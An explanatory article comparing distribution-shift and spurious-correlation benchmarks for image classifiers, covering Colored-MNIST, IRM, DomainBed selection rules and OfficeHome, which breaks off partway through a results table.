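# Benchmarks for distribution shift and spurious correlation: Colored-MNIST, MetaShift, OfficeHome and SubpopBench compared

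## What the benchmarks measure and the terms they use

An image classifier is a program that learns from pictures people have labeled and then assigns labels, such as "cat" or "dog", to new ones. Researchers usually test a classifier on examples it hasn't been trained on but that come from the same source as the training examples. Once the classifier is in use, the source tends to change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a conservation project moves its cameras to a different forest. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Researchers use benchmarks such as Colored-MNIST, OfficeHome, MetaShift and SubpopBench to measure how much such a shift reduces accuracy and to compare methods for limiting the loss.

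Models can perform much worse under distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which shifts arise naturally. One of its models, which classifies land use from satellite images, was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% of images from Africa, although both regions appeared in its training data. *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, a set of slides on the same project by David, Kundaje and colleagues, reports that the macro F1 of a model that recognises animals in photographs from automatic cameras fell from 47.0% to 31.0% when the photographs came from cameras not in its training data. Macro F1 balances false alarms against misses and counts every species equally. Sometimes the cause of such a failure is easy to find. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024)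 describes chest X-ray classifiers that relied on physical features of the scanner, which did not help at a new hospital.

### How a high average can hide a failing group

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, and that 90% of the cats in its training photographs are indoors while 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A rule that ignored the animal and answered "cat" for every indoor scene would be right nine times in ten. A real network will probably combine that shortcut with some genuine evidence about the animal. On 1,000 test photographs with the same mix, its results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

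| Group | Test photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats indoors | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Dogs outdoors | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Cats outdoors | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Dogs indoors | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 917 | 91.7% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 91.7%, but it classifies fewer than half of the indoor dogs correctly. The same classifier would score 66.5% if the test set held 250 photographs of each kind, and 41.3% if the proportions were reversed, so that most cats were outdoors and most dogs indoors.

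In this table, the background is an attribute, a property of an example other than its label. A group is all the examples that share one label and one attribute value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The link between "indoors" and "cat" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but may not hold at test time. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 30%.

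A domain is a set of examples gathered under one condition, such as one hospital, one camera or one style of picture. Some authors call it an environment. A domain normally contains examples of every label, whereas a group contains examples of only one label. All the X-rays from one hospital form a domain, and the X-rays of its healthy patients form a group within it. Usage varies, and Koh and colleagues also use "domain" for demographic subpopulations.

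Ordinary training does little to prevent the failure in the table. Its formal name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and it looks for the classifier *f* that minimises the average loss over the *n* training examples,

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where *xᵢ* is an input, *yᵢ* its label and ℓ a measure of how wrong the prediction is. Every example has the same weight, so a group matters in proportion to its size. Dogs indoors are 5% of the data above, and lifting their accuracy from 30% to a perfect 100% would raise the average by only 3.5 points. Real datasets can be more lopsided. Waterbirds, a standard dataset of land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images. By the count of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, the largest group has 3,498 of them (73.0%) and the smallest has 56 (1.2%). A model could get all 56 wrong and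 still reach 98.8% on the training set.

Group sizes alone do not determine whether a model relies on a shortcut. The shortcut must also be available to the model and easier to learn than the intended task. Bell and colleagues point out that a network that receives only greyscale images cannot exploit a colour cue, however strongly colour and label are correlated in the data.

Worst-group accuracy is useful because it is the lowest accuracy a classifier can have on any mixture of the groups. Yang and colleagues model the training and test data as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions, with the test proportions unknown in advance. They then look for the classifier with the smallest loss under the least favourable proportions. This is the same as minimising the loss on the worst group, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all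 the weight falls on that group. The classifier in the table will therefore score at least 30% on any mixture of those four groups, as long as the photographs within each group stay similar. That minimum doesn't apply to dogs on a beach if none of the groups included beaches.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

The tasks in this literature differ in whether the test data contain anything new and in what the learner may see of those data beforehand.

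In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled examples from the training domains and unlabelled examples from the test domain. For instance, it might train on labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches, then classify sketches. In domain generalisation, the learner has labelled examples from several domains but no examples from the test domain. It can succeed only if some part of the relation between image and label stays the same across domains. No one can check in advance which part that is, and different methods make different assumptions about it.

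Koh and colleagues distinguish domain generalisation from subpopulation shift using mixture weights, the proportions in which each domain occurs in the training data (*q*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ) and the test data (*q*ᵗᵉˢᵗ). Domain generalisation means that no domain occurs in both. Subpopulation shift, as usually defined, means that every domain in the test data also occurs in the training data, but the proportions differ. Researchers usually report average accuracy on the unseen domain for domain generalisation, and accuracy on the worst-performing subpopulation for subpopulation shift.

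Real problems can combine domain generalisation and subpopulation shift. In the satellite dataset, the test images come from later years than the training images (unseen domains) but from the same regions (changed proportions). Yang and colleagues also use "subpopulation shift" more broadly than Koh and colleagues do. They include attribute generalisation, their term for cases where some attribute values in the test data never occur in training, which is close to what others would call domain generalisation.

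These distinctions matter when someone compares published results, because one dataset can serve several tasks. Venkateswara and colleagues introduced OfficeHome in 2017 for domain adaptation, and it is now also widely used for domain generalisation. A method that uses the test images during training, even without their labels, has an easier task than one that doesn't, so comparing their accuracies directly is a mistake.

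### Three datasets and a suite

Three of the four names in this comparison refer to datasets. Colored-MNIST contains handwritten digits with artificial colours, and OfficeHome contains images of everyday objects in four picture styles. MetaShift is a large collection of natural photographs sorted by context, from which researchers create smaller tasks. Bell and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric for ranking methods, so by their definition none of the three is a benchmark on its own. The same pictures can yield two benchmarks that rank methods differently, one using average accuracy and the other worst-group accuracy.

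SubpopBench is a suite, meaning code that trains many methods on many datasets under common rules. In the 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models using 20 methods on 12 datasets. Six of the datasets contain ordinary images, two contain text, and four are medical (three of chest X-rays and one of clinical notes). One of the six image datasets is a version of MetaShift in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the attribute is an indoor or outdoor setting. It is small, with 2,276 training images. Colored-MNIST and OfficeHome are not among the 12.

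Colored-MNIST is probably SubpopBench's thirteenth dataset, added to the code after the 2023 paper. On the project's website, Yang and colleagues now give the number of datasets as 13, but they don't name the new one. Bell and colleagues, who built their study on SubpopBench, include Colored-MNIST in a table of nine benchmarks that they attribute to the suite, although it isn't among the eight they name when describing their experiments. There is no similar evidence that OfficeHome has been added, so OfficeHome and SubpopBench scores come from different protocols as well as different images.

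### DomainBed, the earlier suite

Researchers mostly encounter Colored-MNIST and OfficeHome through an older suite called DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built it because new methods for domain generalisation were appearing every year, each with its own datasets, networks and tuning, and no one could tell which reported gains were real. The first version compared nine methods. The final version, presented at ICLR (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), compares fourteen on seven datasets, using 58,000 trained models.

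DomainBed tests on one domain at a time and trains on the others. OfficeHome's domains are four picture styles, so it requires four experiments, and the score is the average of their accuracies. For every method and test domain, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. It reserves a fifth of each domain's data for choosing among the resulting models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices so that their error bars would reflect chance variation from both the hyperparameter search and training.

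Choosing among the 20 candidates is harder than it sounds. In ordinary machine learning one picks the model that does best on held-out data resembling the test data, but in domain generalisation there are no such data by definition. DomainBed offers three rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. This is sensible if the test domain resembles them.
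- Leave-one-domain-out validation hides a further domain from among the training domains, measures accuracy on it, and does this for each of them in turn. It then retrains with the best settings on all the training domains. The assumption is that training and test domains are draws from one common population of domains.
- Test-domain validation, or the "oracle", picks by accuracy on examples from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this as a valid way to benchmark. They report it to show what better selection might achieve, and they restrict it to one look per combination of settings, at the end of training.

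Their best-known finding is that ERM, with careful tuning, held its own against methods designed specifically to beat it. Across four datasets with published results, their ERM averaged 81.9%, against 81.6% for the best competitor on each one. It lost on one of the four, a dataset of art styles called PACS, by 85.5% to 87.8%. When they ran all fourteen methods themselves, the strongest rival was CORAL, which trains the network so that its internal features have the same mean and covariance in every domain. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for the hidden domains:

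| Selection rule | ERM, Colored-MNIST | ERM, OfficeHome | ERM, all seven datasets | CORAL, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 51.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 67.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 36.7 | 65.7 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 57.8 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say in their abstract that no method beats ERM by more than one point. That is true under two of the rules. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points, although they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM with the number of trials they ran.

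The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. On OfficeHome, replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one of the same family raised ERM's accuracy from 60.0% to 66.5%, while the best specialised method, CORAL, scored only 2.2 points higher than that. Many methods tied with ERM, which is less surprising given that many of them add a penalty term to the ordinary loss and are identical to ERM when the penalty is set to zero. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claim only that the methods brought no substantial gain in their setting, and they leave open whether better implementations would.

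Later work has kept the lesson that equal tuning shrinks many reported gains, while criticising some of the details. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) raises the concern that information about the test domain can leak in even under DomainBed's rules, and recommends testing each trained model on several unseen domains instead of one. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison with 7,402 networks that combine inputs such as video and sound, and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. Their results support this in sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but not in diagnosing motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9% even with equal tuning.

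The averages over seven datasets also hide how differently Colored-MNIST and OfficeHome behave. The selection rule changes ERM's score by less than a point on OfficeHome but by 21 points on Colored-MNIST, where it can also determine whether a specialised method looks useful. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that seeks features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain, scores 52.0% on Colored-MNIST under training-domain validation, about the same as ERM. Under the oracle it scores 67.7%, almost ten points ahead of ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noted that a change of domain in Colored-MNIST alters the relation between image and label, whereas in the other six datasets it mainly alters how the images look.

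## Colored-MNIST: a colour cue that reverses at test time

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built Colored-MNIST for *Invariant Risk Minimization* to demonstrate a failure of ordinary training and a method meant to avoid it. They added noise and colour, with known probabilities, to MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits that even simple networks classify almost perfectly. Because the probabilities are known, anyone can calculate how well each strategy should do, which is impossible with photographs.

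### How the dataset is built

Each image goes through four steps:

1. The digit fixes a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. The preliminary label flips with probability 25%. The result is the final label, the one the classifier has to predict.
3. A colour code starts as a copy of the final label, then flips with a probability that depends on the domain: 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.
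4. The image becomes red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Step 3 copies the noisy label, not the digit. If a handwritten 3 has had its label flipped to 1, it will usually be red in the training data, so its colour gives away a flip that no one could detect from its shape. These are the shares of images, in per cent, for which each cue points to the final label:

| | Training domain, 10% | Training domain, 20% | Test domain, 90% |
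|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both right | 67.5 | 60 | 7.5 |
| Only shape right | 7.5 | 15 | 67.5 |
| Only colour right | 22.5 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Both wrong | 2.5 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Accuracy of a colour-only rule | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Accuracy of a shape-only rule | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A colour-only rule ("red means 1") therefore scores 85% over the two training domains, if they are equally large, and 10% in the test domain. A shape-only rule scores 75% in all three domains.

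Researchers usually treat Colored-MNIST as a domain generalisation problem, but it is also a subpopulation shift. Two labels and two colours make four groups, all of which occur in training, and only their proportions change at test time. The two groups whose colour contradicts the label make up 15% of the training images and 90% of the test images. A rule that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every group, while a rule that uses only colour is always right in two groups and always wrong in the other two.

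### Why ordinary training follows colour

The shape and colour of a digit sometimes indicate different labels. Over both training domains, shape is right and colour wrong in 11.25% of images, while the opposite holds in 21.25%, so colour is right in 65% of conflicts. A classifier that minimises training error should therefore always follow colour. Using shape as well would change none of its predictions, only how confident it should be, which is 94% when the cues agree and 65% when they conflict. In the test domain, the cues conflict in 70% of images, and shape is right in 96% of those conflicts.

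Without the 25% label noise, shape would predict the label correctly every time and would beat colour in training too. *Understanding Domain Generalization*, by Qiao and Low, adds that label noise worsens the effect of spurious correlations on ERM when the training set is finite.

The 75% ceiling applies only to classifiers that ignore colour. Someone who knew that the colours had reversed could predict the opposite label from the one each colour indicated in training, and score 90% in the test domain. But nothing in the training data indicates the reversal, so a method that scored well above 75% in the test domain would deserve suspicion.

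### Invariant risk minimisation

Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training domains, but its reliability varies. A red image has label 1 about 90% of the time in one domain and about 80% in the other. An image of a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 about 75% of the time in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to use the change in colour's reliability between domains to identify which cue will still predict the label at test time.

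IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for features on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training domain. Writing *R*ᵉ for the average loss in domain *e*, the problem is to minimise

Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,

subject to the condition that, for every training domain *e*, no other classifier *w*′ gives a lower *R*ᵉ(*w*′ ∘ Φ).

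With the usual loss functions, the best classifier outputs the expected label given the features, so the condition requires this expectation to be the same in every domain where the same feature values occur. Shape meets this condition, but colour does not. The condition compares probabilities rather than decisions. "Red means 1" is the best yes-or-no rule based on colour in both training domains, so a method that compared only decisions would not rule out colour.

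The problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation contains others. To check a single candidate Φ, one has to find the best classifier for it in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues replace this with a cheaper version called IRMv1, which minimises

Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇ᵥ *R*ᵉ(*v* · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at *v* = 1.

Here Φ is the whole network and *v* is a dummy classifier that multiplies the network's output by a number. The gradient measures whether scaling all of the network's outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in domain *e*. If it would, 1 is not the best multiplier for that domain, and the objective adds a penalty. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

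A small calculation shows how the penalty works. Suppose the two labels are coded as −1 and +1 and the loss is half the squared error. The best colour-only predictor for the pooled training data outputs +0.7 for red and −0.7 for green. These outputs are too small in magnitude for the domain where colour is 90% reliable and too large for the one where it is 80% reliable. The gradients are −0.07 and +0.07, which gives a squared penalty of 0.0049 in each domain. The best shape-only predictor outputs ±0.5 and has zero gradient in both domains, but its average loss is higher, at 0.375 against 0.255. Even in this idealised case, the shape-only predictor scores better than the colour-only one on the IRMv1 objective only if the penalty weight λ exceeds about 24.

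### The original result and how it was tuned

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks with each method ten times and reported these average accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing (calculated) | 50 | 50 |

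ERM's results roughly match the arithmetic. Its training accuracy of 87.4% is slightly higher than colour alone can give, presumably because the network memorised some of the noisy labels. Compared with ERM, IRM is almost 17 points less accurate in training but almost 50 points more accurate in the test domain. The greyscale network cannot use colour, so its accuracy indicates what this kind of network can achieve from shape. IRM's test accuracy is within about six points of that. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted the probability of label 1 against the network's output in each domain. The curves for IRM were closer together than those for ERM but still separated at the extremes, where there are few examples.

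Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods which match the distribution of features within each class across domains could in principle solve the task as well as IRM, because the mix of digits and labels is the same in every domain. If the mix of digits also changed across domains, those methods would fail.

A more serious problem is that the IRM settings behind the 66.9% were chosen using the test domain. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, report that the original experiment used arbitrary settings for ERM, but for IRM it drew settings at random and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all the domains, including the test domain. The released code uses a penalty weight near 91,000, which takes effect after 190 warm-up steps. No one could have chosen that combination from accuracy on the training domains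 alone. The result shows that IRM can find a network that mostly ignores colour, but it doesn't show that a user without access to reversed data would have found it.

### The problem reduced to two bits

Kamath and colleagues asked whether IRM would work even with perfect optimisation and unlimited data. They reduced the task to a label *Y* and two inputs, *X*₁ for shape and *X*₂ for colour, all three equal to −1 or +1. *X*₁ differs from *Y* with probability α, and *X*₂ differs from *Y* with probability β. Only β changes between domains.

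With the original values (α = 0.25, β = 0.1 and 0.2), both IRM and its practical form, the limit of IRMv1 for very large λ, find the intended shape-only predictor. When β is 0.9, this predictor has a squared-error loss of 0.375. ERM has a loss of 0.985, which is worse than the 0.5 from always answering 0.

Kamath and colleagues then changed the numbers slightly, to α = 0.1 with training domains at β = 0.2 and 0.25. Shape is now the more reliable cue, which ought to make the problem easier. The losses were:

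| Domain | ERM | IRM, exact | IRM, practical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, β = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, β = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, β = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The practical form relies on colour more than ERM does and has a larger loss when colour reverses.

This happens because the dummy classifier is a weak test. With squared loss, the gradient vanishes whenever the average of (Φ − *Y*)Φ is zero. This condition constrains only one average per domain, so errors at different inputs can cancel out. The exact version of IRM instead compares the expected label at every value of the features. For α = 0.1, four predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically satisfy the equation in every domain. One always outputs 0, one uses shape alone, and the other two mix shape and colour. One of the mixtures has the lowest training loss of the four, so training with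 the practical form favours it.

Adding domains doesn't help, because the average is a linear function of β, so a predictor that satisfies the equation at two values of β satisfies it at all of them. Kamath and colleagues found that the practical form still selects the same mixture however many training domains one adds with β below 0.28. Solving the equations for other noise levels shows that the two mixtures exist only when α is below about 0.146. The original dataset avoids this problem because its α is 0.25, although its designers had no particular reason to know about the threshold.

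This counterexample is limited because its predictors differ in squared loss but not in accuracy. Each follows shape when the cues conflict, so they all make the same yes-or-no decisions and would all score 90% in the reversed domain. Their squared losses differ because they are not equally confident.

The failure was also milder in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, using 100 randomly drawn combinations of settings. On the original problem, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in test loss, but choosing a network by its results on the training domains would have selected one that did worse than always answering 0. On the modified problem, the two methods did about equally well, although the theory had predicted that IRMv1 would do worse.

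Finite data create a further difficulty, because the noise rates in a real sample will differ slightly between domains by chance, and there may then be no useful predictor that is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by shifting the noise rates in three training domains by half a percentage point or less. After the shift, the practical form no longer found the shape-only predictor and found only the one that always outputs 0. They knew of no principled way to choose a penalty weight large enough to suppress colour but not so large that the network learns nothing.

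### The scores in DomainBed

DomainBed uses the same digits and noise but sets up the experiment differently. It divides the 70,000 images among the three domains and trains a small convolutional network. The usual "Colored-MNIST" score averages the results from all three test domains, not only the reversed one. The table below gives accuracies in per cent. The averages come from the final version of the study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The scores for the reversed domain alone come from their 2020 preprint, whose averages differ slightly.

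| Selection rule | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, reversed domain | IRM, reversed domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 51.5 | 52.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 36.7 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 57.8 | 67.7 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

Under training-domain validation, ERM's average of 51.5% comes from three very different scores, not from guessing: 71.7% and 72.9% when the test domain is one of the two where colour usually agrees with the label, and 10.0% when it is the reversed one. The first two tests are easy because the training data then includes the reversed domain. If a network trains on the domains with 10% and 90% disagreement, colour matches the label exactly half the time overall and is useless, so the network learns shape. Only the test on the reversed domain shows whether a method can resist the colour cue, and it makes up just a third of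 the average.

In that experiment, IRM fails because of the rule used to select a network before testing. Training-domain validation uses held-out images from the domains with 10% and 20% disagreement. On those images, a colour-only network is right about 85% of the time and a shape-only network at most 75%. If one of the 20 candidate networks has learned to ignore colour, the rule will select one that hasn't. As a result, almost every method in DomainBed scores between 51.4% and 52.1%. The exception is ARM, at 56.2%, which gives the classifier a learned summary of the domain along with each image.

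Leave-one-domain-out validation also goes wrong, because it favours a network that has learned nothing over one that has learned the colour cue. Suppose the test domain is the one with 10% disagreement, so that the training domains have 20% and 90%. This method trains a network on one of these and checks its accuracy on the other. The colour cue reverses between the two, so a network that has learned it scores about 10% or 20%, while one that has learned nothing scores 50%. This probably explains why ERM falls to about 46% in each of the two easy experiments in the preprint, while several other methods score almost exactly 50%.

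With the oracle rule, which has access to reversed images, IRM reaches 65.2%, close to the 66.9% of the original experiment. DomainBed's random search could evidently find good settings. It draws λ from between 0.1 and 100,000, and about one draw in six exceeds 10,000. The search tried such networks, but neither of the legitimate rules could identify them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation method without its own selection rule is incomplete, and IRM is a clear example on this dataset.

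### Different rates and different causes under one name

In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) changed the training data, replacing the usual pair of domains, with 10% and 20% disagreement, with a pair at 10% and 50%. Accuracy in the reversed domain rose from 28.3% to 49.5% for ERM and from 15.2% to 57.4% for IRM, so IRM beat ERM only with the wider pair. To see how much the networks depended on colour, they also swapped red and green in the test images. This raised ERM's accuracy from 28.3% to 84.8% with the usual pair, but only from 49.5% to 76.7% with the wider pair.

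Zheng and Teng conclude that larger differences between training domains help a model learn invariant predictions, even under ERM, but ERM's improvement on this dataset has a simpler explanation. ERM doesn't use domain labels, so equal amounts of data at 10% and 50% are equivalent to a single domain at 30%. Colour is then right 70% of the time and shape 75%, which makes shape the better cue. Two identical domains at 30% should give ERM the same improvement. The experiment shows how much the benchmark's difficulty depends on two numbers that its designers picked. It also shows that making shape the better cue on average isn't enough, because an ideal ERM classifier would now follow shape and score 75%, but the real network scored only 49.5%.

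A deeper change concerns why colour and label go together. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compare four versions of the dataset:

- In the anti-causal version, which is the original, the label determines the colour.
- In the confounded version, a third factor influences both the colour and the label.
- The hybrid version combines these two mechanisms.
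- In the covariate-shift version, colour and label go together only because of how the sample was selected. The probability of each label given the complete image stays the same in every domain.

IRM has no advantage in principle in the covariate-shift version, because the same classifier on the whole image is best in every environment, so the whole image already satisfies IRM's condition. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in this case ERM and IRM approach the same solution as data accumulate and need similar amounts of data to reach it. In their experiments, neither method was clearly better on this version. On the other three versions, IRM did much better than ERM under shift, and ERM did poorly however much data it had. This matches their theory for linear and polynomial models, in which ERM stays biased even with unlimited data when there is a confounder or an anti-causal cue.

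Two papers can therefore test IRM on "Colored-MNIST", reach opposite conclusions and both be right. A reader needs to know the colour rates, the test domains, the selection rule and the source of the correlation before comparing their scores.

The source of the correlation also affects how far results on coloured digits apply to photographs. Ahuja and colleagues note that many human-labelled datasets may contain no anti-causal cues, a possibility Arjovsky and colleagues had raised in the imaginary student dialogue that closes their paper. When an annotator labels a picture by what it shows, the picture causes the label, and the relation between them is likely to stay stable across domains, so ERM has a good chance of succeeding. Human-labelled photographs are probably closer to the covariate-shift version of Colored-MNIST than to the original.

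## OfficeHome: the same objects in four picture styles

OfficeHome contains images of everyday objects in four styles. A drawing of a bottle has the same label as a photograph of one. In the usual experiment, a classifier is trained on three styles and tested on the same kinds of object in the fourth. OfficeHome has no cue like the colour in Colored-MNIST, whose relationship to the label reverses at test time.

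### Collecting the images

Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, released the dataset because they considered existing ones too small for deep networks. The most popular, called Office, had about 4,100 images in 31 classes. OfficeHome has 65 classes, among them bottles, drills and scissors, and four domains:

- Art contains sketches, paintings, ornaments and other artistic depictions.
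- Clipart comes from several clipart websites.
- Product contains pictures without a background, which a web crawler gathered from Amazon.
- Real-World contains photographs taken with ordinary cameras.

The Art and Real-World images came from sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr. The team filtered all the images by hand for quality, size and content. Their main difficulty was finding enough public-domain pictures in all four styles, and Art ended up with far fewer than the rest. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, give exact counts, which add up to 15,588 images:

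| Style | Images | Smallest class | Largest class | Accuracy within the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 2,427 | 15 (drill) | 99 (bottle) | 45.0% |
| Clipart | 4,365 | 39 (toothbrush) | 99 (scissors) | 54.0% |
| Product | 4,439 | 38 (post-it notes) | 99 (scissors) | 66.4% |
| Real-World | 4,357 | 23 (marker) | 99 (candles) | 59.7% |

The last column, from the 2017 paper, shows accuracy when training and testing use the same style. Venkateswara and colleagues trained a linear classifier on four fifths of each style's images and tested it on the rest, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy varied by 21 points between styles. Art was the hardest, perhaps partly because it has only about 37 images per class, compared with 67 or 68 in the others. A low score on Art therefore isn't necessarily due to distribution shift.

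### From hash codes to a hidden style

Researchers first used the dataset for domain adaptation, with labelled images in one style and unlabelled images in another. The four styles give twelve ordered pairs, such as Art to Clipart and Clipart to Art.

Venkateswara and colleagues wanted to learn hash codes, short strings of bits that make it fast to search a large image collection. Their network's last layer produces 64 numbers between −1 and +1, and the signs of these numbers form the code. Two codes *h* and *h*′ of length *d* differ in (*d* − *h*·*h*′)/2 places, so raising their dot product makes them more alike. Training combines three terms:

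1. For labelled images, the loss rewards similar codes within a class and different codes across classes.
2. For each unlabelled image, the network turns its similarity to the labelled images of each class into probabilities. The loss is the entropy of those probabilities, which is lowest when the image resembles one class only.
3. A further penalty reduces the difference between the two styles in the distribution of the network's features.

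The second term lets the network learn from unlabeled images. The method classified 45.5% of test images correctly, averaged over the twelve pairs. The best competitor, DANN, which trains features that do not reveal the domain, reached 44.9%. On the older Office dataset, DANN did better, with 75.2% to the method's 73.0%. Venkateswara and colleagues suggested that aligning whole domains without regard to class works less well when there are many classes. This is plausible, but a 0.6-point lead is weak evidence for it.

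OfficeHome became a domain generalisation benchmark when researchers changed the experiment but kept the same images. DomainBed gives the learner no images in the test style, not even unlabelled ones. Researchers also still use the older domain adaptation set-up. *Conformal Risk Minimization for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation via Optimal Transport* (2026) covers all twelve pairs of training and test styles and gives the learner one or three labelled test-style images per class.

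Access to images in the test style can improve accuracy more than two extra labelled training styles. *PAS* (2026), a study of how to predict the success of domain adaptation, reports average accuracies of 72.5% on Art, 58.9% on Clipart and 82.1% on Product for adapted 50-layer networks (ResNet-50) with Real-World as the only labelled style. In DomainBed, ERM with the same type of network and three labelled styles reaches 61.3%, 52.4% and 75.8%.

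### Unfamiliar appearance or a learned shortcut?

Each class looks different from one OfficeHome style to another, but the meaning of the picture stays the same, and no one deliberately tied a cue to a label. A low score can simply mean that the network fails to recognise an object drawn in an unfamiliar way. Some researchers call this kind of change diversity shift, in which the test data have features that the training data lack.

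The class counts rule out style as a strong cue to an object's class. Always guessing the most common class in an image's style would be right for 4.1% of Art images and about 2% of images in each other style, compared with 1.5% for a random guess among the 65 classes. In Colored-MNIST, the colour-only rule is right for 80% or 90% of the images in the usual training domains.

The mix of classes does vary somewhat between styles, and this can affect accuracy without any shortcut. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, prove a bound that separates the two effects:

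*R*ᵗᵉˢᵗ ≤ *R*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ + Σ |*p*ᵗᵉˢᵗ(*c*) − *p*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ(*c*)| *R*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ(*c*) + *L* Σ *p*ᵗᵉˢᵗ(*c*) *W*(*c*).

Both sums run over the classes *c*. *R* is the average loss, *p*(*c*) is the share of images that belong to class *c*, and *W*(*c*) is the distance between the network's features for that class in the training styles and in the test style. *L* limits how fast the loss can change as the features change. The first sum covers changes in the class mix, and the second covers changes in appearance. If the network already handles every class well in the training styles, a change in the mix raises the loss only a little, but a change in appearance can still raise it. Researchers who want a severe change in the mix use a separate version, OfficeHome-MLT, with a few common classes and many rare ones. Its scores are not comparable with those of the original. Yeom and colleagues list ERM at 80.7% on OfficeHome-MLT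 and 66.5% on the original.

Backgrounds are harder to rule out as a shortcut. Photographs of keyboards, for example, probably often show desks. OfficeHome has no background labels, so no one can divide it into groups and compute a worst-group accuracy, as in the example of cats and dogs. The Product style offers a rough check, because a network that depended heavily on backgrounds should do badly on pictures that have none. ERM does almost as well on Product as on Real-World, but objects without backgrounds may also be easier to recognise, and Product was the easiest style in the 2017 test within each style.

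The measured distances between styles fit the explanation that unfamiliar appearance causes many of the errors. A common measure is 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell two domains apart. A value of 2 means perfect separation. With ResNet-50 features, *PAS* gives 1.33 for Art and Real-World and 1.42 for Product and Real-World, but at least 1.81 for Clipart and any other style. By that formula, the classifier confuses Art with Real-World about 17% of the time, but Art with Clipart only 3% of the time. Networks also score lowest on Clipart when tested on a style left out of training.

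Distance between styles is only part of the explanation, because accuracy also depends on the direction of adaptation. Adapting from Clipart to Real-World gives 70.8% accuracy, while the reverse gives 58.9%. Some of this difference may come from pretraining, because a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from many photographs, so Real-World is not truly new to it even when DomainBed holds that style out of training.

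### ERM and CORAL, run twice

CORAL (correlation alignment) adds a penalty to the ordinary loss to match the mean and covariance of the network's features across training domains, in the hope that a new style will share the same statistics.

Chen and Seghouane list DomainBed's results for each style and also trained ERM and CORAL again, with the same type of network. These are the accuracies on the hidden style, in per cent:

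| Hidden style | ERM, DomainBed | CORAL, DomainBed | ERM, 2026 rerun | CORAL, 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 61.3 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
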